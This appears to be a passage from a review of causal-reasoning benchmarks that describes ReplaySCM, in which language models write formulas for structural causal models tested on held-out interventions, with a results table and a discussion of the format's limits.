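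All these methods try to infer a hidden model from its predictions or activations. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) instead requires the system to write the model down. Each of the benchmark's 1,300 items contains several "worlds", which are tables of 0s and 1s that one structural causal model produced under different interventions. The system must give a logical formula for each variable that depends on others. A program then runs the formulas on the worlds in the prompt and on held-out worlds with new interventions. It fixes the variables that the intervention sets, copies the root variables (those with no causes) from the data, and computes the rest. Formulas that behave correctly get full credit, however they are written.

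Suppose A is a root variable, B copies A, and C always equals both in the training worlds. The formulas "C = A" and "C = B" then fit those worlds equally well. In a held-out world where someone sets B to 0 while A is 1, the first formula predicts C = 1 and the second predicts C = 0.

Some items give the causal order of the variables, some hide it, and some also hide which variables are roots. In the table, "fit" is the percentage of problems on which the system reproduced every training world, and "pass" is the percentage on which it also got every held-out world right. The language models had no tools and could not revise their answers. The last row shows results for a conventional program that searches for formulas that fit.

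| System | Order given: fit | Order given: pass | Order hidden: fit | Order hidden: pass | Roots also hidden: fit | Roots also hidden: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 29.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2 | 26.0 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Symbolic search | 98.0 | 59.6 | 90.0 | 53.6 | 95.0 | 56.0 |

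Batzoglou concludes that hidden structure is the main difficulty, which is clear when the roots are hidden. But hiding only the order made little difference to how often GPT-5.4 fitted the training worlds. On 100 problems that appeared both with the order shown and with it hidden, the model did slightly better with it hidden (62% against 58%).

With the order given, the search program fitted the training worlds in 98% of the problems but passed the held-out worlds in only 59.6%, so the training worlds often left several models possible. As in the DiscoverPhysics audit, a system could fail because the evidence did not determine the answer. Batzoglou therefore made a version with extra training worlds, adding them until none of the alternatives found by the language models or the search programs still fitted. In this version, every language-model answer that fitted the training worlds also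 passed the held-out ones. The remaining failures came from not finding a model that fitted the evidence, and they were still more common when the order was hidden. Batzoglou does not claim that only one model fits, because the searches may have missed some.

Most causal benchmarks for language models ask for single answers, such as what would have happened to C if B had been 0, rather than a whole model. A guess is right half the time when the answer is 0 or 1, and a wrong rule may give many correct answers. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 reproduced an average of 69.7% of the held-out worlds but passed only 29.2% of the problems. It also identified most of the links between variables, but got the complete set right in only 28% of its answers. When a benchmark asks for a whole model, one set of formulas must account for every intervention, so a system can't use a different rule for each question.

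The format also has limits. A model that answers causal questions well might be unable to write the formulas it requires, and a model that writes correct formulas might not use them in its other predictions. The worlds are also simpler than most real cases. Their roots are visible and nothing else is random, so there is no noise to infer, and the correct formulas answer counterfactual questions as well as interventional ones. This rules out ambiguities like the one between the shift and mirror models. Single counterfactual questions can cover cases with hidden noise if the builder knows the equations that generated those cases.

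In another part of the benchmark, the language model received a causal model that fitted the training worlds and had to produce a rival that also fitted, together with an intervention that would distinguish the two. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 84% of these problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 95%, although Gemini had found a fitting causal model of its own on 11% of the same problems. Language models may be useful for proposing the rival explanations that a benchmark has to distinguish. Most of the successful rivals were small edits to the supplied causal model, so the result is weaker evidence that language models would find rivals that differ more from it.
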